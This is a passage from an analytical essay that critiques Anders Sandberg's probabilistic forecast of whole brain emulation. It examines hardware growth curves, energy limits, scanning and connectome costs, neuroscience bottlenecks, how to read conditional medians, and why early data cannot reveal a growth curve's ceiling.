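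The first two rows differ widely for the years in which they overlap. AI Impacts also found slow progress around the time Sandberg was writing. In its data from about 2011 to 2017, the price of the cheapest hardware was falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years. The last CPU figure probably understates progress. It averages four benchmarks, and on one of them the cost of computation rose, perhaps because AI increased demand for chips good at that kind of arithmetic. The other three give figures between 0.024 and 0.051.

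The table also illustrates Sandberg's objection to assuming that the latest rate will continue forever. Depending on the type of chip, the latest rate would give tenfold growth in six years or in seventy-one. GPUs and AI chips are probably the better guide for emulation, because a brain model has many similar parts that a computer can update in parallel.

Measured progress looks slow next to the fitted curves. The extended Koh and Magee series stood at about 10^2.8 MIPS per dollar in 2014. Reaching that dataset's median for 2100 requires price-performance to grow by 18 orders of magnitude in 86 years, an average of 0.21 orders of magnitude a year. Growth must be faster than this earlier on because the curves flatten towards the end. Reaching the Nordhaus median requires only six orders of magnitude by 2100, but if the curves are close to their ceiling by 2040, as Hanson thought, most of that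 growth has to come before then, again at roughly 0.2 a year.

None of the series that run past 2014 has sustained that pace. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's 2025 GB300 chip offers 37 times the performance per dollar of its 2016 P100. At 0.21 orders of magnitude a year, the gain over nine years would have been nearly eightyfold, and at the 2000–2014 rate about 180-fold. In an earlier study, Epoch AI found that GPU price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, or 0.12 orders of magnitude a year. Both measured rates are nearer to 0.14, the long-run average that a pure exponential would follow. So far, the fit Sandberg considered conservative has come closer to the actual growth rate.

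The 2023–2025 figure is less certain than its 90% interval of 36% to 66% a year implies. Epoch AI bootstrapped the interval from twelve quarters of data, but neighbouring quarters contain mostly the same chips. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then rose to about 100% a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so the trend depends largely on one change of product. The figure also measures peak theoretical performance, and real programs often achieve much less.

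The absolute level is harder to compare because Epoch AI counts bit-operations, the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each. Its average for the end of 2025 is 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, or 4.4 × 10¹⁰ operations at 32 bits. This conversion overstates the chips' speed at 32 bits, because they reach their top speeds at lower precision. Even so, a billion dollars' worth of chips would be about 230 times too slow for level 5. Closing that gap would take 9 years at the rate of 2000–2014, 14 years at Epoch AI's recent rate, and 29 years at the rate Coyle and Hampton found for GPUs after 2015.

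Slower growth doesn't prove that a ceiling is near. Growth was also slow in the 1960s and 1970s, and an S-curve fitted at the end of that period might well have shown computing levelling off, just before the two decades of its fastest growth.

### Energy efficiency and the Landauer limit

Sandberg applies the same resampling and type of curve to energy efficiency, the number of operations a computer performs per joule. The data come from work by Jonathan Koomey and colleagues, and the historical improvement is called Koomey's law. Sandberg combines these curves with the emulation scenarios to estimate how much power the first emulation would use.

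Energy efficiency has a firmer limit than price-performance. Erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. This minimum, called the Landauer limit, is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. After 2050, more and more of Sandberg's curves approach or exceed it. Then either progress slows or engineers have to build reversible computers, which avoid erasing information. Extreme cooling doesn't help much, because going from 300 to 3 kelvin lowers the limit only a hundredfold, and the cooling itself takes energy.

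In most scenarios the first emulation uses far more power than a biological brain, and in some it needs more electricity than the world produced when Sandberg was writing. He expects energy to be a constraint mainly in the earlier scenarios where hardware is the bottleneck. When the necessary neuroscience arrives late, computers have had decades to become more efficient, and an emulation may need very little power.

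However, the model leaves energy costs out of the budget. It also draws the energy curve independently of the hardware curve, although Sandberg thinks the two would probably improve together. These omissions have large consequences at the high end. At the Koh and Magee median for 2100, one dollar buys hardware that performs 7.7 × 10²⁶ operations per second. If each operation erased a single bit, the hardware would give off at least 2.2 megawatts of heat and cost about $220 an hour to run, with electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

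The same assumptions give a minimum running cost for an emulation. At level 6, the Landauer limit implies 29 kilowatts, or about $3 an hour. At level 9, it implies 2.9 gigawatts, or nearly $300,000 an hour. Real operations erase many bits, so costs would be higher. This is a physical basis for a cost floor of the kind Hanson doubted, but it applies to running costs. The floor would fall if electricity became cheaper and disappear if computing became fully reversible.

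## The inputs that are assumed and not fitted

Sandberg says his model is in many ways "merely a convolution of given prior distributions", because apart from the fitted computing curve, it mostly combines his own guesses. Neuroscientists have since produced enough evidence to check several of those guesses.

### The level of detail and the budget

For each scenario, the program draws the level of detail needed, with a mean around detailed electrophysiology (level 5 on the 2008 roadmap's ladder) and a spread of one level. If the draw is normal, centred on level 5 and rounded to the nearest level, 38% of scenarios need level 5, 24% need level 4 and 24% need level 6. Fewer than 1% need level 8 or above, but two participants in the 2007 workshop suspected that levels 8 or 9 would be necessary, so the distribution looks somewhat too narrow at the top.

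The budget is between $1 million and $1 billion, with every tenfold range equally likely, so half of the projects have less than about $32 million to spend on computing. The choice of level matters far more than the budget, because going from level 5 to level 6 alone multiplies the computing requirement by a thousand, as much as the entire range of budgets.

The details that might matter include gap junctions (direct electrical links between neurons), glial cells, and neuromodulators, which are chemicals that change how neurons respond to other signals. Zanichelli and colleagues propose collecting very detailed data on worms, fish and flies to find out which of these a faithful model needs. Until someone does this, there is little reason to narrow the range of the draw.

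The budget is easier to criticise. A leading supercomputer costs about $600 million, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and only 7% of the model's projects have that much. Hanson objected that budgets never grow, but drawing a single typical project is also a problem. The arrival date is the date of the first emulation, and if several groups are trying, the best-funded one will usually have enough hardware first. The model would need the largest budget in the field, which is probably near the top of the range or above it.

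### Memory

Sandberg's assumption that memory would be ready long before processing power was once reasonable, as a comparison of two supercomputers shows.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. The lower figures are for a neuron treated as a single point, and the higher ones for a neuron divided into five compartments. The simulation therefore needs roughly 20 to 130 operations per second for each byte of memory. Japan's Earth Simulator performed about 4 per byte in 2004, so it would have run out of processing power first. El Capitan, twenty years later, performs about 320 per byte, so it would run out of memory first. Between the two machines, processing power grew 42,400-fold and memory only 540-fold.

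For a whole mouse brain, these estimates come to about 10¹⁴ operations per second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chip is fast enough, but it holds only 288 gigabytes, so the model would need four to seven chips. These chips would have to exchange signals constantly, because an ordinary simulation updates every neuron and synapse about every 0.1 milliseconds. Event-driven programs avoid much of this work by updating a synapse only when a signal arrives. They help less with detailed models of ion channels, because the state of the channels changes continuously.

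This makes the model's hardware dates too early, though perhaps not by much. If memory keeps doubling every 2.2 years, as it did between those two supercomputers, a sevenfold shortage lasts about six years. A project could instead buy seven times as many chips, which would use up most of a tenfold increase in its budget. The delay from slow links between chips is harder to estimate because it depends on how the brain's wiring is divided among the chips.

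### Scanning

Sandberg assumes that serious research on scanning will start within 30 years of 2014. By this he means a shift from small exploratory scans to an industrial effort aimed at whole brains. The model draws the time between that start and a successful scan from a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 10 years. About 16% of the draws are negative, and the program removes the minus sign, so −4 years becomes 4. This raises the mean to about 11.7 years.

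If all start dates in the window are equally likely, the average scanning date is around 2041. But in about 13% of scenarios, a project can scan a whole human brain at the necessary resolution by the end of 2026, which nobody is close to doing. The largest efforts that Zanichelli and colleagues describe at synaptic resolution aim for 10 cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of a mouse brain. If the industrial phase for human brains has not begun and is equally likely to start at any time between now and 2044, the average scanning date moves to about 2047.

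The ten-year mean comes from a comparison with the effort to sequence the human genome. A closer comparison is the effort to map connectomes, which record every neuron in a nervous system and the connections between them. The first connectome covered the 300 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and took 15 years of mostly manual work, ending in 1986. On 3 September 2026, the journal *Cell* published a connectome of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons. ilSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* reports that the collaboration behind it lasted about a decade. A human brain has more than 20 million times the volume of that fly's nervous system. Both teams had to develop their methods as they worked, so a later project could go much faster. It would still need an enormous increase in capacity to map a human brain in the same time.

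Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of the fastest electron microscopes would need about four years to image a mouse brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres. By the same arithmetic, imaging a human brain in ten years would take about 19,000 of these microscopes. At half a million to ten million dollars each, the microscopes alone would cost between $10 billion and $190 billion. Sandberg mentions that the model puts no budget constraint on scanning, so by using ten years he implicitly assumes that someone will pay for this or that scanning will become much cheaper.

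Storage would be difficult too. Uncompressed images of one human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, more than a tenth of the world's estimated digital storage capacity in 2025. Compression has reduced similar data 128-fold without harming later analysis. The same ratio would reduce the total to about 20 exabytes, which is very large but feasible to store.

After imaging, software traces each neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues put the full cost of mapping a neuron at about $16,500 for the original worm connectome and roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Even at $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

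Mammalian neurons are also harder to trace, because they are larger and have more complicated branches. Proofreading a fruit fly brain took about 19 minutes per neuron, but proofreading just the local branches of one of the more difficult cells in the mouse cortex takes about 40 hours. By early 2025, people had fully proofread only about 2% of the roughly 100,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. In a similar volume of human cortex, they had finished 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

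Automation may change this quickly. A 2025 preprint from Google researchers reports that their PATHFINDER system makes proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality images. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay from 2026, describes how much such tools have changed expectations for the mouse. In 2023 a report from the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, put the cost of proofreading a mouse connectome at $7–21 billion and the whole project at up to 17 years. The essay's author now thinks about five years and $100 million would be enough. Besides PATHFINDER, this estimate relies on two newer techniques:

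- Expansion microscopy swells the tissue so that light microscopes can resolve much finer structures.
- Protein barcodes give neurons distinct colours, so that software can match up their separated pieces.

The essay gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic microns of tissue per hour. If that means an hour of human work, a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours, or $74 million at the $10 an hour that Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced proofreaders. At the same rate, a human brain would cost about $180 billion. The mouse estimate is plausible if the tool works as well on a whole brain as it did in tests, but a human connectome still needs roughly another hundredfold improvement.

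Another weakness of the scanning draw is that it is the same for every level of detail. Electron microscopes show the shapes of neurons and where they connect, but very little about the molecules in them. A level 5 emulation needs data on ion channels, and a level 7 emulation tracks protein concentrations. Expansion microscopy can label proteins, but so far only about twenty at a time and in small samples. A scenario that needs a finer level should usually have a later scanning date as well as a larger computing requirement.

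### Neuroscience

The time needed to learn how to turn a scan into a working model starts from the same date as scanning, but has a standard deviation of 30 years. Sandberg considers it the hardest input to estimate. Forecasters usually look at how long similar projects took, but he argues that nobody will know which projects are similar until they largely understand the problem, and by then the comparison will be of little use.

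Because the standard deviation is so large, the treatment of negative draws matters a great deal. With a mean of 20 years, for example, a quarter of the draws would be negative, and removing their minus signs, as the program does for scanning, would raise the average to 29 years.

The worm gives some idea of how long this step can take. Researchers have had its connectome for forty years and still can't faithfully emulate an animal with 300 neurons. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can reproduce basic crawling but not the worm's ability to learn or to follow chemical gradients.

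One reason is that the wiring diagram omits some of the signals between neurons. In an experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, Randi and colleagues used light to activate individual worm neurons and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the connectome, because neurons also influence each other through chemicals released outside synapses.

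Forty years probably overstates how hard the problem is, because researchers could not control worm neurons with light until 2005, and even today fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. Still, the worm makes the shortest draws look unrealistic. The human brain also presents a difficulty that the worm doesn't. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that it will never be possible to record all of its neurons individually, so researchers will have to infer what each neuron does from its structure and molecules, using rules learned from smaller animals.

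Researchers have made progress on such rules. Experiments in mouse cortex have shown that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. In 2024 Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 report, and his colleagues built a model of a fly brain with over 127,000 simple spiking neurons. They set the strength of each connection from the number of synapses in the connectome, and fitted only one number, a scaling factor for the whole brain. The model's predictions matched 91% of 164 experimental results, mostly about feeding and grooming. But its neurons don't fire unless stimulated, and it leaves out gap junctions and most effects of neuromodulators. The model is good evidence that wiring alone explains some circuits, but it covers only a small part of what a fly does.

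Computing power no longer limits fly brain emulation. *FPGAFly* (2026) fits a connectome of 166,700 neurons on a single reprogrammable chip. Researchers still lack the information to set the model's parameters, and several projects from 2026 show how easily training can hide this gap.

The clearest example is *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues, 2026), which connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one because the trained network made up for the wrong brain, even though worms have no legs and the model explains nothing about either animal.

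*A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) keeps the fly's wiring fixed but trains a separate number for each connection, so that the network can solve sums such as 38 + 45. Flies can't do this, so the network's success is evidence of what training can achieve with that wiring, not of how a fly's brain works. Hobbyists have also used the male fly connectome to play the video game *DOOM*, but as ilSoftware.it points out, they chose which neurons would control which commands.

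Untrained models are a stricter test because they have fewer ways to compensate for mistakes. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) takes this approach with another fly. Researchers still have to choose how the simulated neurons connect to the body, and a poor choice could make the brain model look better or worse than it is.

### Why a brain-sized simulation is not an emulation

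In November 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex. It ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that performs more than 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. According to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations is Changing How We* (2025), the model contains about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions. It simulates electrical signals along the branches of each neuron.

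The team built the model from the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and of connections between regions. Nobody has mapped every synapse in a whole mouse cortex, so the model's individual connections can't be copied from a particular animal. It may behave like a typical cortex, which would make it useful for studying epilepsy or Alzheimer's disease, but it has none of the memories or habits that a real mouse would have stored in its synapses. Tadashi Yamazaki, one of the project's leaders, calls it "only the first step". In the terms of Sandberg's model, the project had enough hardware for part of a mouse brain but no scan to run on it.

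The same applies to a larger simulation of the human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model by Lu and colleagues with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, and 47.8 trillion synapses. It used about 14,000 graphics chips and ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Lu and colleagues estimated the connections from brain scans with a resolution of three millimetres, so each point in a scan covers a huge number of neurons. They then adjusted the model until its activity resembled that of a person in an MRI scanner. Many different sets of connections could give the same match, so the model provides little information about the real ones.

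*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a research roadmap, considers a "coarse-grained" twin of the mouse brain feasible within five years and puts a primate twin about ten years away. A coarse-grained model could have the right number of neurons but much less detail than Sandberg's scenarios usually require.

### The latest of the three dates

The arrival date is the latest of the three, as in this example with invented draws:

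| Input | Draw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start of serious research | 14 years after 2014 | 2028 |
| Scanning time | −4 years, changed to 4 | Scan ready in 2032 |
| Neuroscience time | 25 years | Neuroscience ready in 2053 |
| Level of detail | Level 5 | C is 10²² operations per second |
| Budget | $100 million | Needs 10⁸ MIPS per dollar |
| Price-performance | 10^2.8 MIPS per dollar in 2014, growing by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year | Hardware ready in 2040 |

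The hardware is ready in 2040, but the emulation doesn't arrive until 2053 because neuroscience is the bottleneck. With ten times the budget, the hardware would be ready in 2035, but the arrival date wouldn't change. If the emulation needed level 6 instead, the hardware wouldn't be ready until 2055 and would become the bottleneck. Whether an input matters therefore depends on the scenario, and a faster curve for computing brings emulation forward only when hardware is the bottleneck.

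Taking the latest date also makes the forecast later than any of the three dates would suggest alone. For independent dates, the probability that everything is ready by year t is the product of the separate probabilities:

P(arrival by t) = P(hardware by t) × P(scanning by t) × P(neuroscience by t)

Suppose each date has a median of 2050. The chance that all three are ready by 2050 is then ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. For an even chance of arrival, each must have a 79% chance of being ready, because 0.79³ is about 0.5. If the three dates follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 15 years, they reach 79% in 2062. A forecaster who reported the latest of the three medians would be twelve years too early. The error is smaller when one date is usually much later than the others, because that date then mostly determines the arrival date.

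The dates for scanning and neuroscience aren't independent in the model, because both depend on the same randomly drawn start date, so a late start delays both. If the start date is spread evenly over 30 years, the correlation between them is about 0.2 when the neuroscience times keep their full standard deviation of 30 years. It rises to about 0.3 if the program makes negative neuroscience times positive, which narrows their spread.

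Correlation makes the latest date earlier, because dates that move together are less likely to include one unlucky late draw. In the extreme case of two identical dates, there is no extra delay. For two normal distributions with the same mean, the same standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the later date comes after the mean by an average of

σ √((1 − ρ)/π)

With a σ of 15 years, this is 8.5 years if the dates are independent, 7.6 years if their correlation is 0.2, and 7.1 years if it is 0.3. The shared start therefore changes the result by only about a year.

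The real connections are probably stronger. Sandberg suggests adding feedback between scanning and neuroscience, since better scans help researchers understand the brain, which helps them decide what to scan. Faster chips also help scanning by allowing better software for tracing neurons. And if emulation turns out to need finer detail, all three steps become harder. If the forecast for each step is held fixed, including these links would reduce the extra delay from waiting for the last step.

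## The dates the model gives and how to read them

Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios with the Koh and Magee data and reported the years by which a quarter, half and three-quarters of the successful ones had produced an emulation. He did the same in the appendices with Nordhaus's data and with a pure exponential.

| Hardware fit | 25% | Median | 75% | Before 2040 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, Koh and Magee | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 2.4% | 20% |
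| S-curve, Nordhaus | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 10% | 51% |
| Exponential | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | not reported | 0% |

The dates in the first two rows are conditional arrival dates, so they leave out every scenario in which emulation never arrives. The exponential eventually passes any finite requirement, so the last row includes every scenario and its dates are unconditional. With 100,000 scenarios, the random error in a share like 20% is only about a tenth of a percentage point, so the differences between the rows come from the data and the assumptions.

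### Putting the failures back in

Sandberg gives 2064 as his median for when whole brain emulation will first be available, if it ever arrives. People quoting these dates can easily drop that condition, as AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* does.

To recover the chance of arrival by year t, multiply the conditional probability F(t) by the share of scenarios that succeed at all. If p is the "never" share,

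P(arrival by t) = (1 − p) × F(t)

Medical statisticians use the same formula in what they call mixture cure models. *Using mixture cure models to address algorithmic bias in diagnostic timing* applies one to autism, because some children will never develop the condition, however long researchers follow them. Applied to Sandberg's results, the formula gives:

| Chance of arrival | Koh and Magee | Nordhaus |
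|---|---|---|
| Before 2040 | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| By the conditional 25% date | 20% (2053) | 12% (2047) |
| By the conditional median | 40% (2064) | 25% (2059) |
| By the conditional 75% date | 60% (2080) | 37% (2074) |
| Ever | 80% | 49% |

With the Koh and Magee data, the chance of an emulation by 2064 is 40%. It reaches 50% once emulation has arrived in 62.5% of the successful scenarios, since 0.5/0.8 is 0.625. That happens between 2064 and 2080, and interpolation gives a date in the early 2070s. With Nordhaus's data, the chance never exceeds 49%, so there is no unconditional median date.

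Sandberg remarks that if emulation doesn't arrive this century, there may remain a "tail probability ≈10%" of later success. Taken literally, this is the chance of success for someone who reaches 2100 without an emulation. That would require 97% of the successful scenarios to arrive by 2100, which seems unlikely because a quarter of them are still to come in 2080 and the distribution has a long tail. He more likely means that about 10% of all scenarios succeed after 2100. In that case, out of every hundred scenarios, 70 succeed before 2100 and 10 of the remaining 30 succeed later, so someone in 2100 who still had no emulation should put the chance of eventual success at about one in three.

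More generally, each year without an emulation makes "never" more likely. The updated probability is

P(never, given none by t) = p / (1 − (1 − p)F(t))

For Koh and Magee, this probability rises from 20% at the start to 33% in 2064 and 50% in 2080. For Nordhaus, it reaches 68% in 2059 and 81% in 2074. It has barely changed since 2014, because Sandberg's model makes arrival before 2030 very unlikely. The lack of an emulation in 2026 is therefore no evidence for or against the model.

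All these figures assume that emulation is possible in principle. There is no good estimate of how likely that is, but Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked 312 neuroscientists a related question. They asked for the probability that someone could, in theory, use a complete structural map of a laboratory animal's perfectly preserved brain to build an emulation that reproduces the animal's long-term memories. The median answer was 40% if the only recordings of brain activity came from other animals of the species, and 62% if researchers had also recorded the animal's own brain cells.

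Multiplying these answers by the 40% chance of arrival by 2064 would give 16% or 25%. I wouldn't put much weight on either number. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues got responses from only 7% of the conference attendees and 12% of the memory specialists they contacted, and the question concerns one route to emulation, through a preserved brain. Respondents were also less pessimistic about emulation in general. Only about a tenth of them gave a human emulation less than a 10% chance of ever being achieved. Still, the answers show that the assumption is substantial and that many neuroscientists wouldn't accept it.

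### Why the gloomier data give the earlier date

Nordhaus's data lead to much lower price-performance in the long run and to failure in more than half of the scenarios. Yet the median date is five years earlier than with Koh and Magee's data.

Selection explains much of this. When computing levels off at a low ceiling, scenarios that need a lot of it fail rather than arrive late, so they drop out of the median. The remaining scenarios need little computing or have a large budget, and they tend to arrive early.

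In an invented example, three of ten scenarios succeed, in 2040, 2050 and 2060, and the other seven fail. The median date among the successes is 2050. If better computers let four of the failed scenarios succeed in 2090 and nothing else changes, the median moves to 2090, even though four scenarios have improved and none has become worse.

*Heterogeneity's Ruses*, by the demographers Vaupel and Yashin (1985), collects effects of this sort, in which progress looks like failure. For instance, if medicine saves frail people when they are young, more of them survive into old age, and mortality among the old can rise even though nobody's prospects have worsened.

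Selection explains only part of the difference. Even with the failures included, Nordhaus's data give a 4.9% chance of arrival before 2040, against 1.9% for Koh and Magee's. By interpolation, the two datasets give about the same chance of arrival by around 2050, and Koh and Magee's data give the higher chance for later dates. Nordhaus's data are therefore more alarming for someone who cares about the 2030s, but less so for someone who cares about the whole century.

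### Why the curve with a ceiling comes first

The other odd result is that the exponential's median date is 51 years later than the S-curve's, even though the exponential has no ceiling. Most of the gap comes from the exponential's lower growth rate.

But the 51-year gap is also between a conditional median, which leaves out the S-curve's failures, and an unconditional one. Counting those failures moves the S-curve's median to the early 2070s and shrinks the gap to a little over 40 years.

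As expected, the ceiling eventually puts the S-curve's probability of emulation below the exponential's. The S-curve never gives more than an 80% chance, while the exponential reaches 75% in 2129 and keeps rising. If the exponential's dates have a roughly bell-shaped distribution, its probability passes the S-curve's in the 2130s.

### Which technology arrives last

Sandberg also counted how often hardware, scanning or neuroscience was the bottleneck. His percentages must refer only to successful scenarios, because with Nordhaus's data hardware is the last to arrive in 32%, yet it prevents emulation in 51%. The next table gives his figures both as he reported them and as shares of all scenarios, with the failures counted under hardware.

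| Bottleneck | Koh and Magee, successes | Nordhaus, successes | Koh and Magee, all | Nordhaus, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 56% | 32% | 65% | 67% |
| Scanning | 8% | 17% | 6% | 8% |
| Neuroscience | 35% | 51% | 28% | 25% |

The published figures point to different main obstacles for the two datasets. If the scenarios in which emulation never arrives are included, hardware is the limit in almost the same share of scenarios for both, about two-thirds. The datasets differ in whether hardware delays emulation or prevents it. With the exponential model, hardware is generally the last requirement to be met, though Sandberg gives no percentages.

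Hardware-limited scenarios also tend to be later than the others. Sandberg attributes this to the late tail already described and to the 30-year window for the start of research, which keeps many scanning and neuroscience dates fairly early.

He says these shares depend heavily on the model. Recent evidence gives little support for putting hardware first. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the shortage of data as a more fundamental limit than memory or the links between chips. Researchers rarely have both a wiring diagram and activity recordings from the same animal, and recordings alone often can't determine a model's parameters.

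*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one human emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips. xAI's Colossus contains more than that, so on this estimate the processing power already exists. The memo leaves open whether scanning or neuroscience would come last, because nobody knows how many measurements of individual neurons it would take to learn how they change over time. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, much less than scanning a human brain. A hundred million would cost $5–10 billion and could be the project's largest expense.

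The memo's estimate is for fairly simple models of neurons, and more detailed ones could make hardware the bottleneck again. Scanning's 8% share also looks too low, because the model's scanning times are so optimistic.

### The limit on requirements, and a possible error in units

Sandberg concludes from a plot of computing requirements against arrival dates that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10²⁷ MIPS, which he describes as roughly the proteome level.

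These two descriptions don't match. A rate of 10²⁷ MIPS is about 10³³ operations per second, while the estimate for the proteome (level 7) is 10²⁶. A figure of 10²⁷ operations per second would match level 8, which is next to the proteome level. So the unit is probably wrong, which makes the figure a million times too large.

Whichever unit is right, the plot is weak evidence for a limit. It shows only successful scenarios, and fewer than 1% of all scenarios need level 8 or above if the levels are drawn as described earlier. Even if all of those succeeded, the top of the plot would be almost empty.

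More seriously, the program may have made the same mistake and compared computing power in MIPS with requirements in single operations per second. If so, it set the requirement a million times too high. Two of the results suggest that it made this mistake.

Sandberg reports a "never" share of 20% for Koh and Magee. Even at the 5th percentile of the fitted curves for 2100, a project with $32 million, the middle of the budget range, could buy 4 × 10²² operations per second, four times what level 5 needs. A rough calculation over all levels gives a share of about 5%, or 19% if the requirements are a million times higher. The calculation assumes that the logarithm of price-performance in 2100 follows a normal distribution below its median.

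The second is the exponential's median of 2115. Level 5 on the same budget needs about 10^8.5 MIPS per dollar. Price-performance was about 10^2.8 in 2014, and at the long-run average of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year it would reach that requirement around 2055. A fitted line can start below the real data, but at that rate it would have to start more than eight orders of magnitude below to arrive in 2115. If the model used a requirement a million times too high, the line would only have to start about two and a half orders too low, which is believable.

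The Nordhaus results, however, fit the correct units better. The rough calculation gives a "never" share of 39% with those units and 77% with the inflated requirement, and the reported share is 51%. Sandberg may have introduced the error when he switched datasets for version 1.2, which might also help explain why the Nordhaus run has more arrivals before 2040. Confirming this would require checking the program itself.

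If the error is real, the Koh and Magee hardware dates are too late. Six orders of magnitude of growth take 24 years at the 2000–2014 rate. The arrival dates would move earlier by less than 24 years, because neuroscience would become the bottleneck in many scenarios. Far fewer scenarios would end in "never".

### How far the results depend on data and curve

Sandberg writes that alternative data and curve fits "do not change the conclusions drastically". This is correct for one of his conclusions, that the probability of emulation can go from negligible to geopolitically relevant within a few decades. The middle half of the arrival dates spans 27 years with either S-curve and 28 with the exponential. But the three versions share the same assumptions about the level of detail, the budget, scanning and neuroscience, so it isn't surprising that their spreads are similar.

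The claim is hard to defend for the dates themselves. The medians of the S-curve and the exponential are 51 years apart, nearly twice the width of that middle half. The chance of emulation by 2100 is about 70% with Koh and Magee's S-curve, between 37% and 49% with Nordhaus's, and just under 25% with the exponential. Someone deciding whether to prepare for emulation this century could reasonably act differently on each of these. Nothing in the data justifies averaging them with equal weights, which would give roughly 45%.

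The "never" share is even less stable, at 20%, 51% or zero. Medical researchers have a similar problem when they estimate what fraction of patients a treatment has cured. *Survival Extrapolation Incorporating General Population Mortality Using Excess Hazard and Cure Models*, a tutorial on such estimates, warns that the estimated fraction can be very sensitive to a wrongly specified model. Those researchers have data on which patients relapsed. No comparable data exist for whole brain emulation, which has not yet arrived, so the "never" share depends entirely on the extrapolated ceiling and the assumed requirements.

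Better hardware data would help less than one might expect. Sandberg points out that if computing improves faster than his exponential fits, hardware stops being the main constraint and the arrival date depends more on scanning and neuroscience, which makes the forecast less certain. If computing improves slowly, the date depends heavily on the level of detail. At the long-run rate, for instance, the step from level 5 to level 6 takes about 21 years. The median of 2064 is best read as the result of combining Sandberg's own guesses about these inputs with one particular fit, assuming emulation arrives at all.

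## Why early data do not reveal the ceiling or the inflection point

The fitted ceiling determines in how many scenarios emulation never arrives, and if the S-curve describes the logarithm of the data, it also changes the arrival dates. Sandberg estimated that ceiling from historical computing data. Seven years later he co-wrote *Sigmoids behaving badly*, which argues that early growth data can't reveal a curve's ceiling. The paper doesn't discuss brain emulation, but it mentions predicting where Moore's law will end as an example of the problem.

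### A brake that has not come on yet

The argument starts from the general growth equation

y′ = k·H(y)·y

where H is the general braking function from earlier, which the paper calls the damping term. Dividing by ky gives H = y′/(ky), so H at any level is the growth rate there as a fraction of the original growth rate. A record that stops at some level contains information about H only up to that level. The ceiling is where H reaches 0, and the inflection point is where H(y)·y is largest. Before the inflection point, both lie beyond the end of the record. Early data are good for estimating k, but not much else.

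To estimate the ceiling from early data, a forecaster has to assume a shape for H. The logistic curve assumes a straight line, 1 − y/L, so a slight early slope determines where H reaches zero, which is the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues see no general reason to expect a straight line. For example, the first people to buy a new technology may behave quite differently from the majority who buy it later, in which case early sales contain no information about the final total. The paper also describes two simulated epidemics, each in a population split into groups of 10% and 90%. The groups' immunity and incubation periods differ between the two simulations, yet the case counts match for 18 days before they diverge widely.

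The damping term H = min(1, 2 − 2y/L) from earlier gives an even simpler example, because growth is exactly exponential up to half the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues plot this curve for ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. All four curves are identical up to a level of 0.25, as is the curve for a ceiling of a million, so no number of perfect measurements below 0.25 could distinguish them. The inflection point is also at L/2, where the damping begins, so earlier data contain no sign of it.

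Statisticians call a model identifiable if unlimited observations would determine its parameters. This family is not identifiable from early data. The logistic curve is, because three exact measurements fix all three of its parameters. If the measurements y₁, y₂ and y₃ are equally spaced in time, and u stands for 1/y, the ceiling is

L = (u₁ + u₃ − 2u₂) / (u₁u₃ − u₂²)

This formula is extremely sensitive to measurement errors. Suppose the true values are 1, 2 and 4. This growth is exactly exponential, so the denominator is zero and there is no finite ceiling. If the middle measurement is 1% too high, the formula gives a ceiling of 53. An error of 5% gives 13, and an error of 10% gives 7.9, about twice the last measurement. If the middle measurement is 1% too low, the percentage growth rate appears to rise, and the formula gives a negative ceiling, which is meaningless.

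### How much data it would take

A logistic curve differs very little at first from the exponential that matches its early growth, E = L·e^(k(t − t₀)). In terms of E, the logistic curve is y = E/(1 + E/L). Taking logarithms gives

ln y = ln E − ln(1 + E/L)

The last term is the gap between the two curves on a logarithmic plot, and it is the only sign of the ceiling in the data. When y is 1% of the ceiling, the exponential is 1% higher than the logistic curve. At 10% of the ceiling it is 11% higher, and at the inflection point it is twice as high. So if individual machines scatter around the trend by a factor of two, the gap is smaller than the scatter until the inflection point.

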